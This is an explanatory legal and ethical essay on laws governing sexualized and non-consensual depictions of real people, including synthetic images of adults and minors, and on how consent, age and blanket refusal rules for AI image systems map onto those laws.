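# Consent, Age and AI Refusals: Rules for Sexualized Depictions of Real People

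## Sexual images of real people: the laws and the refusal decision

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. The older form, often called revenge porn, is a real photograph or film shared by, for example, a former partner. The newer form is the synthetic intimate image, in which software uses a real person's likeness to produce a nude or sexual picture of something that never happened. Nudification tools make these images from ordinary photographs. General-purpose AI models can also make them unless the provider (the company that develops or sells the model) prevents it.

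Providers therefore have to decide how a model responds when a user asks for a sexualized depiction of a real person, who is often not the user. Such a depiction is an image, video, audio clip or text that presents someone as nude, partly undressed or in a sexual way. All sides agree that the model must refuse if the person is a child, but they disagree about adults. The law offers several possible tests, such as whether the person consented, whether anyone could recognise them, what the maker intended and what harm followed. Legislators wrote these tests mainly for courts, which judge depictions that already exist, whereas a model has to comply or refuse before the depiction is made.

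### From real photographs to synthetic ones

American states began passing laws against sharing intimate images without consent in about 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Some states, including New York, expressly covered digitally altered images. Congress gave victims a federal right to sue in 2022 but did not expressly cover altered images, and the briefing treats the question of whether that right extends to fakes as unsettled.

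Laws built around private material fit fabricated images badly, because a fabricated image shows an invented body and so, unlike a leaked photograph, exposes nothing private. An Australian policy commentary, CODEA's *The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024*, describes doubts about whether the older federal offence covered synthetic images at all. The Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* repealed the old definition of "private sexual material" and replaced it with an offence that applies whether the material is unaltered or "has been created, or altered in any way, using technology".

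In England and Wales, section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, in force since 31 January 2024, covers sharing a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. The phrase "appears to show" extends the section to convincing fakes.

In October 2023, students at a US school used nudification tools on photographs from two classmates' social media profiles, and the families went on to ask for federal action, as *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) recounts. Miers accepts that the harm is serious but regards the resulting law, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), as a censorship tool. The Act created separate offences for authentic images and for "digital forgeries", its term for synthetic images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. For images of adults, prosecutors must show that the depicted person had a reasonable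 expectation of privacy if the image is authentic, or that the person did not consent to its publication if it is a forgery.

### Making, sharing and supplying

A law on synthetic images can target the person who makes the image, the person who shares it, or whoever supplies the tool.

Criminal laws on sexual deepfakes of adults most often target sharing. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, compared such laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly and found that a range of jurisdictions punish distributing these images, while a smaller but growing number also punish making or soliciting them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publishing a forgery or threatening to, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. Someone who makes a forgery of an adult and keeps it on a laptop commits no offence under the Act. Even sending the image to one friend might fall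 outside it, since Congress did not define "publish" and the Congressional Research Service thinks a court could read the word as dissemination to the public. The Australian federal offence is wider, because "transmit" there includes making material available. Creating or altering the image is only an aggravating factor, which raises the maximum sentence for the person who transmitted it from six years to seven.

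The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a realistic intimate image of another adult without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent, even if nobody else ever sees the image. The government brought the offence into force on 6 February 2026, after what the law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), describes as the controversy over Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. A companion offence covers requesting such an image, and the requester is guilty even if no image results. It may still not cover prompts that an AI tool refuses, because the section describes requests directed or made available to "persons", which fits a commission posted on a forum better than a prompt typed into software.

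South Korea goes further. In September 2024, a parliamentary committee approved an amendment that lets prosecutors charge makers of sexual deepfakes without proving intent to distribute (Asia Business Daily, *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished*). The amendment also criminalized possessing, buying, storing or watching such material. Lawmakers added the word "knowingly" after some worried about people who come across it by accident. The Ministry of Justice (2024) lists the amended act as promulgated on 16 October 2024.

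The newest laws target the supply of tools for making these images. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing", including a program or a service, for use as a generator of purported intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the supplier did so for that use. A supplier has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. A parallel offence in the same Act covers generators of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and has no defence based on consent. The second offence had not yet come into force in July 2026.

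The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends its AI Act to similar effect. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban; the member states' governments and the European Parliament each added one in 2026. The adopted ban covers providers whose systems are meant to generate non-consensual intimate material or CSAM, and providers whose systems do so as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without adequate safeguards. It also forbids deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use a system for non-private purposes, from using any system to make such material.

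Australia has given a similar job to its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The bill that Parliament passed on 25 November 2026 authorises the commissioner to remove "nudify" apps and content (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The commissioner does this through a removal notice to the website or app itself, according to McConvey (2026) in *Australia shifts online safety debate from age checks to platform accountability*.

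| Law | Date | Act targeted | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Deepfake Sexual Material Act | In force 3 September 2024 | Sharing | Transmitting sexual material of an adult without consent; up to 6 years, or 7 for someone who also made it |
| South Korea: sexual violence crimes act, Article 14-2, as amended | Promulgated 16 October 2024 | Making, sharing, possessing | Up to 7 years for making, even with no proof of intent to distribute; up to 3 for knowing possession or viewing |
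| United States: TAKE IT DOWN Act | Signed 19 May 2025; platform duty from 19 May 2026 | Sharing | Publishing, or threatening to publish, authentic images or realistic forgeries; up to 2 years for adult victims, 3 for minors |
| England and Wales: Sexual Offences Act, section 66B | In force 31 January 2024 | Sharing | Sharing, or threatening to share, a photograph or film that shows or appears to show someone in an intimate state |
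| England and Wales: Data (Use and Access) Act, section 138 | In force 6 February 2026 | Making, requesting | Creating or requesting a realistic intimate image of an adult without consent |
| England and Wales: Crime and Policing Act, section 99 | In force 29 June 2026 | Supplying | Making or supplying an intimate-image generator; up to 3 years |
| European Union: Regulation 2026/1744, amending the AI Act | In force 27 July 2026; ban applies from 2 December 2026 | Supplying, making | Marketing AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or CSAM, or using them for that purpose |
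| Australia: Digital Duty of Care Bill | Passed 25 November 2026 | Supplying | Regulator can order the removal of nudification apps and content |

The penalties show that legislators differ on how serious these acts are. In England, only a magistrates' court can try the offence of making an image, and the maximum sentence is measured in months, while supplying the tool can lead to three years in prison. In South Korea, making an image can lead to seven years.

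In federal countries, state laws also matter. Bailie lists Florida, Texas, Victoria, New South Wales and South Australia among the states that punish making an image where the federal law does not.

### How a refusal differs from a verdict

A refusal occurs when an AI system declines to produce what a user has asked for. Some refusals come from the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests. Others come from filters that block a prompt before it reaches the model or an image before it reaches the user. The EU regulation lists "refusal training" among possible safeguards, which also include data cleaning, content classification and abuse detection.

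An AI model's decision to refuse a request has little in common with a court's verdict under the relevant law. A court rules on something that has already happened. In a prosecution under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, someone has published the image, the depicted person can testify about whether they agreed and how it affected them, and the prosecution must prove every element of the offense beyond reasonable doubt. If the depicted person is an adult, those elements include that the publisher intended harm or that publication caused it.

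When deciding whether to refuse, a model has the request, the conversation so far and perhaps an uploaded photograph. Nobody has published anything yet, so the model cannot judge whether publication caused harm. The depicted person is usually absent, so the model has to rely on the user's account, and the user may be lying.

A wrongful conviction can also do far more harm than a wrongful refusal, since it can send someone to prison rather than leave a user without a picture. That is a good reason to refuse on much weaker evidence than a court would need. But a model tends to treat similar requests alike, so a refusal rule works more like a law than a ruling in one case. If the rule is too broad, it blocks every lawful user whose request falls under it.

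The law also varies by place. Suppose a user uploads a holiday photograph of an adult former partner and asks for a realistic nude version, promising to show it to nobody. The former partner has not agreed to this. In Manchester, the user commits an offence as soon as the image exists. The same is true in Seoul, where the user faces a much longer sentence. An American user commits no crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act unless the image is shared, but may well commit one under state law in Florida. In Australia, the federal offence requires transmission, while Victoria punishes production. The EU's ban on use does not apply to purely private users, though the provider may be in breach for offering a system that reliably produces such images and lacks safeguards. A provider could try to apply a different rule in each place or choose one strict enough for all of them.

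Until recently, how well a model refused was largely a matter of company policy. Under the supply laws, it can now help determine whether a provider has taken "all reasonable steps" in England or has adequate safeguards in the EU. Neither test requires every answer to be right. The EU regulation concerns outcomes that users can reproduce, and it calls for providers to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. A known weakness left unfixed is therefore a bigger legal problem than a one-off image.

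### Consent, age and blanket rules

Most of the dispute over what a model should do comes down to a choice among three refusal rules, or some combination of them.

Under a consent rule, the model refuses to create a sexual depiction of a real person unless the person agreed to that specific depiction. Under an age rule, it refuses if the person is, or appears to be, under 18. Under a blanket rule, it refuses for any identifiable real person, regardless of age or consent. A person is identifiable if someone could recognise them by face, likeness, name or another distinguishing feature.

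The consent rule is the closest to the statutes, most of which make consent central for adults and deal with minors separately. However, it depends on whether the person depicted consented, which is the fact a model is least able to establish. A provider that adopts the rule for adults also needs an age rule, because a child's agreement makes no difference.

An age rule alone would be much too weak to satisfy the laws in the table. It would let the model produce the picture of the former partner for anyone who asked, as long as the person in the photograph was plainly an adult.

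A blanket rule, by contrast, refuses too much. It turns away an adult who wants a nude picture of themselves, although the TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts people who publish forgeries of themselves and the EU ban does not apply where the depicted person has given explicit consent. In *Taking stand against abusive technology*, which announced action on nudification tools, the Australian communications minister likewise promised not to restrict "legitimate and consent-based" AI services. A blanket rule leaves the model with less to determine, but the model must still determine whether a person is real, which is easy with a film star's full name and hard with a first name in a short story.

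### The depicted person's age and the user's age

In debates about AI and sexual content, "age" can mean the age of the person depicted or the age of the user. The age rule concerns the person depicted, while separate rules govern which users may see adult content.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec, the company's written rules and expectations for how its models behave. These principles include extra care around sexualized roleplay and explicit material. OpenAI also described a system that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor and gives the under-18 version to anyone whose age it cannot establish. These measures depend on the user's age and don't address the age or consent of people in images, so a verified adult can still upload a photograph of a 14-year-old or of a colleague who has not consented.

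Regulators sometimes use age checks on users in the hope of also reducing non-consensual images. Seven nudification services withdrew from Australia or introduced age verification after the eSafety Commissioner threatened legal action, according to Michael West Media's *Deepfake AIs shut down as beefed-up social ban looms*. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, conceded that age checks are no "silver bullet" but expected them to reduce the creation of non-consensual material as well as keep children off the services. An effective age check might have kept out the students who used the tools in the American school case, but it would not have stopped an adult with the same photographs.

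A teenager who asks for a sexualized image of themselves is both a user too young for the content and the depicted minor whom the age rule protects. The model must therefore refuse, even though the person depicted is the one asking.

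## Consent in the statutes

A model that follows a consent rule needs a definition of consent, and American, English and EU law define it differently. Under all three, consent must come from the depicted person, not from the user or the original photographer. The laws differ on which act the person must agree to and how specific the agreement must be. Of the three, only English law expressly protects someone who reasonably but wrongly believed that the person had agreed.

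| | United States: TAKE IT DOWN Act | England and Wales: Sexual Offences Act, as amended | European Union: AI Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of consent | Affirmative, conscious and voluntary authorization, free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion | Agreement by choice, with the freedom and capacity to choose | Freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent |
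| Act it must cover | Publishing the image | Making the image and, separately, sharing it | The particular generation or manipulation |
| Mistaken belief in consent | No express rule | No offence if the belief was reasonable | No express rule |
| Proof | Prosecution proves that consent was absent (forgeries of adults) | Prosecution proves that both consent and reasonable belief were absent | Providers of systems built for intimate images need a way to demonstrate consent |

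### Authentic images and forgeries in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" by someone free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. Because the authorization must be affirmative, a person who posts swimsuit photographs and stays silent about edited versions has not consented to them. Agreement obtained by lying isn't consent either. For example, an adult has not consented if she lets a photographer publish a synthetic nude of her because he promises that only students on a closed art course will see it, when he has always meant to sell it to a pornography site.

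Lack of consent, as the Act defines it, is an element of the offence only for forgeries of adults. For authentic images, the offence depends instead on whether the defendant knew or reasonably should have known that the person depicted had an expectation of privacy when the image was taken or obtained.

Both offences also require that the person did not voluntarily expose "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. The meaning of that phrase is fairly clear for a leaked photograph but not for a forgery. An adult film performer, for example, has exposed her body commercially, but not in the scene the forgery shows. If a court decided that her earlier films counted, she would lose the Act's protection against later fakes because she had agreed to appear in those films. The more natural reading is that she never exposed what the forgery depicts, because the scene never happened.

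Under two further provisions, agreeing to the creation of an image does not establish consent to its publication, and neither does showing or sending it to someone else. If a woman makes a synthetic nude of herself and sends it to her partner, who then posts it online, he can't use either act as proof that she agreed to the posting. Both provisions also cover authentic images, which indirectly brings consent into the privacy-based offence.

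These provisions concern publication, which happens after an AI model has decided whether to create an image. If a provider copied the American test into a refusal rule, the rule would depend on whether the depicted person agrees to publication, even though the model's role is to create the image. Proof that the person agreed to the image's creation would not establish what the user may do with it afterward.

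### Reasonable belief in England and Wales

English law applies the consent test to making the image itself. Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, a person consents if they agree by choice and have the freedom and capacity to make that choice. The maker of an intimate image is guilty only if the depicted person did not consent and the maker did not reasonably believe that they consented. The same test applies to anyone who requests an image.

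Bailie notes that some countries' new consent-based creation offences do not require proof of the offender's motive. Under these laws, a man who makes a nude image of a colleague as a joke can't defend himself by showing he meant no harm, because he needs her consent or good grounds for thinking he had it.

In *DPP v Morgan* (1975), the House of Lords held that a man who honestly believed a woman was consenting was not guilty of rape, however unreasonable his belief. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 replaced that rule with a requirement of reasonable belief, and Parliament used the same standard when it added the image offences. Under section 66B, which covers sharing, whether a belief is reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to find out whether the person consented. The section also recognises general consent that covers a particular act of sharing,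 so a couple need not discuss each picture.

This standard matters most in relationships. If a wife has asked her husband several times to make synthetic nudes of her, and he makes another without knowing she has since changed her mind, he has a decent argument that his belief in her consent was reasonable. A man who takes a woman's picture from social media because a stranger in a chat group told him she was "fine with it" has almost no such argument. Both men might tell an AI model "she's happy for me to do this". A court can hear about the marriage and the chat group, but the model usually has only that sentence. A later section discusses whether it could check.

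Other countries have similar rules. According to Bailie, the Netherlands punishes producing or possessing a sexual image of a person without their knowledge or consent. One Dutch distribution offence applies if the holder knew, or reasonably should have known, that someone had produced the image deliberately and without consent. The body in a synthetic image may belong to nobody, so New South Wales expressly requires the consent of the real person the image is meant to represent. Denmark has prepared changes to its copyright rules that would give people more control over their voices and images in deepfakes. Consent would then look more like a licence, though Danes are still debating whether copyright is the right framework and whether the new rights are needed.

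### The five conditions in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added the ban on intimate-image generators to the AI Act, has the strictest wording on consent. The ban covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, unless they have given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation".

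The amendment doesn't define these words. They come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to the amendment's recitals (the explanatory passages before its binding articles), providers should collect consent in compliance with the GDPR. The GDPR is therefore the natural guide to what each condition means.

An adult may agree to let a photographer use an AI system to make a synthetic nude portrait of her. Her consent is freely given only if she had a real choice, which is doubtful if the photographer is also her employer and she fears for her job. It must be specific, so agreeing to a nude portrait does not cover a video of sexual activity. It must be informed, so she has to know who will use her photographs and for what purpose. It must also be unambiguous, which requires a clear action, and leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not enough. Where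 the GDPR calls for explicit consent, as it does for certain sensitive uses of data, including data about a person's sex life, she must also state her agreement expressly. Uploading a photograph of herself to a service is a clear action, but probably not an explicit statement that she wants a nude version.

The last five words of the EU wording, "for that generation or manipulation", may be the most demanding. Under them, a general "make whatever you like of me" looks weak, because the person has not agreed to any particular picture. Under English law, a partner's standing permission to make such images could well be enough. It is less clear whether the EU wording requires someone to approve each image in a batch or allows them to approve a described set in advance. I expect regulators to accept advance approval, but the text does not settle the question.

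The Commission may address such questions in guidance. On 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect, it published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, and it is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

Changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate image needs no consent of this kind. The ban does not cover such edits because they do not expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity shown. The recitals also allow medical professionals to generate nude depictions for diagnosis or treatment with the patient's explicit consent, such as mammograms and anatomical simulations. They can do so without consent when the patient can't give it, for instance in an emergency.

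The separate ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material has no consent clause, since a child's agreement cannot make such material lawful. It exempts only conduct that national law does not treat as "without right". Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, explains that this lets member states provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes.

### Who has to prove what

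In an American or English criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove that the depicted person did not consent, usually through that person's own testimony. If the evidence raises the possibility that the defendant reasonably believed the person consented, English prosecutors must also disprove that.

The American position on mistakes about consent is less certain. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires that the defendant "knowingly" published the forgery, but it specifies no mental state for the lack of consent. Someone who sincerely believed that the depicted person had consented might still be guilty on a literal reading. But American courts often presume that a knowledge requirement extends to the facts that make conduct criminal, so the defendant would have a serious argument.

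Removal requests under the same Act need far less proof than criminal convictions. The depicted person, or someone authorized to act for them, sends the platform a signed request with a brief statement of their good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, along with any relevant information. They don't have to prove this in court first. A platform that removes the image in good faith, based on facts that make unlawful publication apparent, is protected from liability even if the image turns out to be lawful. A refusal by an AI model has more in common with removing an image than with convicting a person.

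The EU approach puts more of the burden on companies. If a system is intended to generate intimate images, the recitals call for its provider to distribute it in a way that enables "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent". Similarly, under the GDPR, an organisation that relies on a person's consent to use their data must be able to show that the person gave it. A service that sells synthetic nudes to consenting adults would therefore need records from the people in the pictures. A box ticked by the customer to promise that everyone has agreed would be poor evidence.

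The provider of a general-purpose chatbot, by contrast, doesn't have to collect consent, but if users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce non-consensual images, it needs adequate safeguards against them. It can either build a reliable way of checking consent or block the whole category of images. Blocking is much easier, so a law that expressly permits consensual images may in practice push many providers to block those too.

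### Changing one's mind

People sometimes agree to an intimate image and regret it later, often after a relationship ends. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no express rule on withdrawing consent. If the person withdraws it before publication, the publisher no longer has their authorization and the forgery offence can apply. Withdrawal after publication is harder to fit into the Act, because both the offence and the removal process concern images published without consent. A person who agreed to publication in March and asks for removal in June may therefore have no right to it under the Act, although the platform is free to remove the image anyway.

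In England, the creation offence depends on whether the person depicted consented when the image was made. Withdrawing consent later does not make a lawful image unlawful, and a former partner who only keeps the image does not commit the creation offence. If he makes a new image or shares the old one, he needs consent for that act.

The GDPR gives people an express right to withdraw consent at any time and requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful, but a consent-based image service would have to stop generating new images of the person once they withdrew. The GDPR does not cover individuals acting for purely personal purposes, so it offers little help against a former partner running the software on a home computer.

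### Sexual privacy and autonomy

The moral case for requiring consent starts from the idea that people should control their own sexual lives, including who sees them in a sexual way. The American law professor Danielle Citron, in *Sexual Privacy* (2019), argues that control over access to one's body and intimate information is necessary for autonomy, close relationships and equality. Her account also covers fabricated images, because a fake sex video gives the victim a sexual identity she did not choose and shows it to other people, even though it reveals no fact about her body. This resolves a problem with older privacy laws, which focused on whether an image had exposed a secret.

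Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley, law professors in Britain, use the title phrase of *Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2017) to cover both creating and distributing private sexual images without consent. The harms they identify include loss of dignity, privacy and sexual autonomy, and damage to victims' physical and mental health. They also describe a cultural harm, in which a society that tolerates such images treats women's consent as unimportant. The term "revenge porn" hides much of this because it suggests the wrong depends on a vengeful motive.

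Both accounts explain why consent can change the moral character of an image even when the image itself is the same. A woman who commissions a synthetic nude of herself exercises her sexual autonomy, while a colleague who makes the same image behind her back overrides it. Both accounts explain less easily what is wrong when the colleague makes the image, looks at it alone and deletes it, a case that English law now treats as a crime.

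### The private-fantasy objection

The philosopher Carl Öhman set out this problem in *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020) as three beliefs that seem inconsistent. Most people think it is wrong to make deepfake pornography of someone without their consent, even for private use. Most also think that a private sexual fantasy about the same person is normally permissible. Yet if nobody else ever sees the image, it is hard to name a morally relevant difference between the two, since both are sexual representations of a real person who has not consented and may never find out.

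Unlike a thought, someone can steal an image file, or its maker can share it. This risk is a good practical reason for a law against making such images, and for a model to refuse to make them. But if the wrong lies in the risk of exposure, the argument has little force against someone who reliably deletes the image at once, and it also applies to an explicit private diary.

Öhman's solution is to judge the permissibility of deepfake pornography as a social practice. He argues that a fantasy and a strictly private deepfake may well be equivalent in isolation, but he thinks the wider practice matters because it overwhelmingly depicts women and contributes to their degradation. Critics can answer that sexual fantasies also reflect an unequal society. His argument is also difficult to use in support of a consent rule. If the wrong lies in what the practice does to women as a group, one woman's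 consent would not obviously remove it, and a deepfake of a man would be wrong for some other reason or not at all.

Claire Benn replies in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that consent to a sexual act is separate from consent to a sexual image. A woman who agrees to sex has not agreed to be filmed. If the image needs its own consent, it can still need it when no sexual act took place, because it still depicts her. This argument fits the English and EU laws well, but it does not explain why being the subject of a picture should matter so much more than being the subject of a fantasy, and it may not persuade someone who sees no difference between them.

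Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins reach a more divided conclusion in *Deepfake Pornography and the Ethics of Non-Veridical Representations* (2023). They argue that distributing a deepfake without consent violates a person's right not to have others tamper with their social identity, which is roughly who they are in other people's eyes. Realistic images are especially troubling because viewers find them hard to doubt, even when they know the images are fake. But an image that only its maker sees does not change the person's standing with others in the same way. Story and Jenkins find private creation worrying but do not call it inherently wrong.

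The case for requiring consent is therefore stronger for sharing than for strictly private making, where it depends more on the risk of a leak or on a contested claim about what it means to be depicted. This helps explain why legislators acted against sharing first. The private-fantasy objection is weaker, though, as an argument that an AI model should comply. A person can fantasise without help, but a user who asks a model for an image is asking a company's system to make it, and the company has no comparable claim to privacy in what it produces. A refusal also leaves the user as free to imagine as before.

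## Age in the statutes

Consent can make a sexual image of an adult lawful, but almost never one of a child. American, British and EU law all treat anyone under 18 as a child for this purpose. The harder legal questions are when a synthetic image counts as an image of a child, and whether a state may punish someone for an image that shows no real child.

### Why consent stops counting

The most familiar reason is incapacity. Someone who agrees to a sexual image accepts that strangers may still be looking at it in thirty years. A 13-year-old can't weigh that risk, or easily say no to an adult who asks. The argument gets weaker towards 18, since many 17-year-olds understand the danger better than some adults do. A fixed age is still defensible because, without one, a court would have to decide how mature each child was, and an adult who knew that a "yes" would protect him would have a reason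 to pressure the child into giving it.

American constitutional law relies more on the abuse involved in making the material. In the leading U.S. Supreme Court case, *New York v. Ferber* (1982), a Manhattan bookseller had sold two films of young boys to an undercover police officer. The jury acquitted him on the charges that required proof of obscenity but convicted him under a provision that did not. Under American law, a work is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value.

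In *New York v. Ferber*, the Court upheld the conviction, so states could ban sexual images of real children without proving obscenity. Its reasons included the harm to the children used, the financial motive that sales give producers, and the material's "exceedingly modest, if not de minimis" value. In a passage quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, Justice Byron White added that the films were a "permanent record" of the children's participation and that circulation made the harm worse. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court let states punish possession at home too, reasoning that this would reduce demand.

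These arguments about production apply poorly when nobody filmed a child. But a synthetic image of a real child still has a victim. Her classmates may see it, or someone may threaten to send it to her parents. She can no more consent to it than to a photograph, and that incapacity is a sufficient reason to ban it.

An invented child cannot give or withhold consent, so a ban on images of invented children needs another justification. Its defenders argue that offenders use such images to groom real children, that the images make abuse seem normal, and that investigators waste time searching for victims who do not exist. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Virtual Child Pornography* (2002), found the evidence of harm to actual children inconclusive. He objected instead that the material eroticises inequality and so contributes to the subordination of women. Like Öhman's argument about deepfakes,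 his objection is to a whole genre, and people who accept it can still doubt that it justifies prison.

### The ban that the Supreme Court struck down

In 1996, Congress extended federal law to any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated images. The 1996 law also covered material promoted as showing a minor. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry sued, and in 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down both provisions in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*.

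The majority distinguished the case from *Ferber* because virtual material "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". FIRE's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* notes that the ban was also broad enough to cover adult actors who looked like minors, although the *Ferber* majority had suggested young-looking adults as a lawful alternative to using children. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* reports that Justice Anthony Kennedy worried the ban could cover a picture in a psychology manual or a film of *Romeo and Juliet*.

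The government offered four justifications, and the Court rejected them all:

- Offenders could use virtual images to seduce children. The Court replied that the government can't ban speech fit for adults because children might come across it.
- The images could encourage abuse. The Court found the connection too remote.
- Virtual images could sustain the market for real ones. The Court thought the opposite more likely, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing real children if fakes sold just as well.
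- Prosecutors could struggle to tell real images from virtual ones. The Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

The last answer has aged worst. In 2002 a convincing fake took skill and money, and now it takes a prompt.

The ruling did not affect the separate provision covering altered photographs of real children, which nobody had challenged. The Court remarked that such images "implicate the interests of real children".

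### The current federal definition

Congress rewrote the law in 2003. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct is "child pornography", the statutory term for CSAM, in any of three situations:

- Its production involved a real minor engaging in that conduct.
- It is a digital or computer-generated image that is, or is indistinguishable from, an image of a minor engaging in it.
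- Someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in it.

"Indistinguishable" means that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the image showed an actual minor. It does not apply to drawings, cartoons, sculptures or paintings. The term is narrower than "appears to be", but as written it still covers a photorealistic image of a child who does not exist. Another section of the code largely removes that coverage by allowing a defence if defendants can show that no actual minor was used. The defence is not available when the image shows an identifiable minor.

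For AI requests about real people, the provision on identifiable minors matters most. Viewers must be able to recognise the person depicted as an actual person, but prosecutors need not prove that person's identity. The person must also have been under 18 when the image was made or altered, or the maker must have used a picture of them as a minor. An image made from a school photograph of a woman who is now 30 can therefore meet the definition.

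Federal appeals courts have upheld this provision. In *United States v. Bach* (2005), the Eighth Circuit affirmed a conviction over an image that combined a well-known boy's face with another child's body. The Fifth Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Mecham* (2020), where the bodies belonged to adults. Both courts treated the recognisable child as a victim even though the child had not taken part in the conduct shown.

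### Obscene images and *United States v. Anderegg*

The 2003 legislation also created an offence limited mainly to obscene material, unlike the 1996 ban. Section 1466A of the U.S. Code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers visual depictions of any kind, including drawings and cartoons, even if the minor depicted does not exist. For some graphic content, prosecutors can show that the depiction lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value instead of proving obscenity in full. The section punishes production, distribution and receipt, and makes possession a separate offence. A person charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police.

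*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) limits the possession offence. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. Judge Lee (2026), writing for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, applied that rule to AI images in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*.

Prosecutors allege that Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make realistic sexual images of children, and that he sent such material to a minor. They concede that the images in the charges do not depict an actual child and cannot be linked to one. On 25 August 2026, the court held that the Constitution barred the charge of possessing the images at home. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and transferring them to a minor remain.

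The government argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene material about adults. The court disagreed, because that decision was based on the privacy of the home. The government also repeated much the same justifications that had failed in 2002, and the court considered itself bound to reject them. It did not rule out stronger evidence that virtual images lead to abuse, but its own review of the research was inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that about 44 percent of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had also engaged in aggravating conduct, before or during the offence. That figure does not show that the images caused the conduct, and the Commission had earlier reported that most research did not find that viewing alone causes sex offences.

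Two of the three judges added that the Supreme Court should revisit the subject. In their concurrence, Lee argued, though the government had not, that demand for synthetic images might increase demand for real ones, because researchers had found hundreds of real CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If so, the reasoning that justified punishing private possession in *Osborne* could apply again. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

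The Eighth Circuit, however, upheld a section 1466A conviction over anime images in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images whether the children in them are real or fictional. The two rulings can be reconciled, since Seaton was convicted of receiving the images and Anderegg's successful challenge concerned possession. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

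*Anderegg* gives AI providers very little protection. The right to possess obscene material at home does not include a right to have someone else supply it. A hosted service that makes such an image and sends it to a user is producing and distributing it, although prosecutors would have to prove that the company did so knowingly. The decision also does not protect a user who wants a sexual image of a real child, because the government had conceded that no real child was involved in that case.

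### Minors in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The federal definition of CSAM does not cover every nude image of a minor. "Sexually explicit conduct" includes real or simulated sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of intimate parts, but not nudity alone. A synthetic image of a 15-year-old standing naked in an otherwise ordinary scene might fall outside the definition, even if it humiliates her. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of CSAM, supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act partly for this reason. NCMEC's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* describes the Act as closing the gap for intimate images of minors that do not meet the CSAM definition.

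For minors, the U.S. Congress left out the requirements that a forgery be published without consent, that it show something the person had not exposed in a public or commercial setting, and that it not be a matter of public concern. The Congressional Research Service explains that the prosecution must instead prove that the defendant knowingly published the image and intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. A boy who posts a forged nude of a classmate to embarrass her can't defend himself by showing that she agreed to it. A parent who posts a holiday picture of a naked toddler without either intention commits no offence under the Act.

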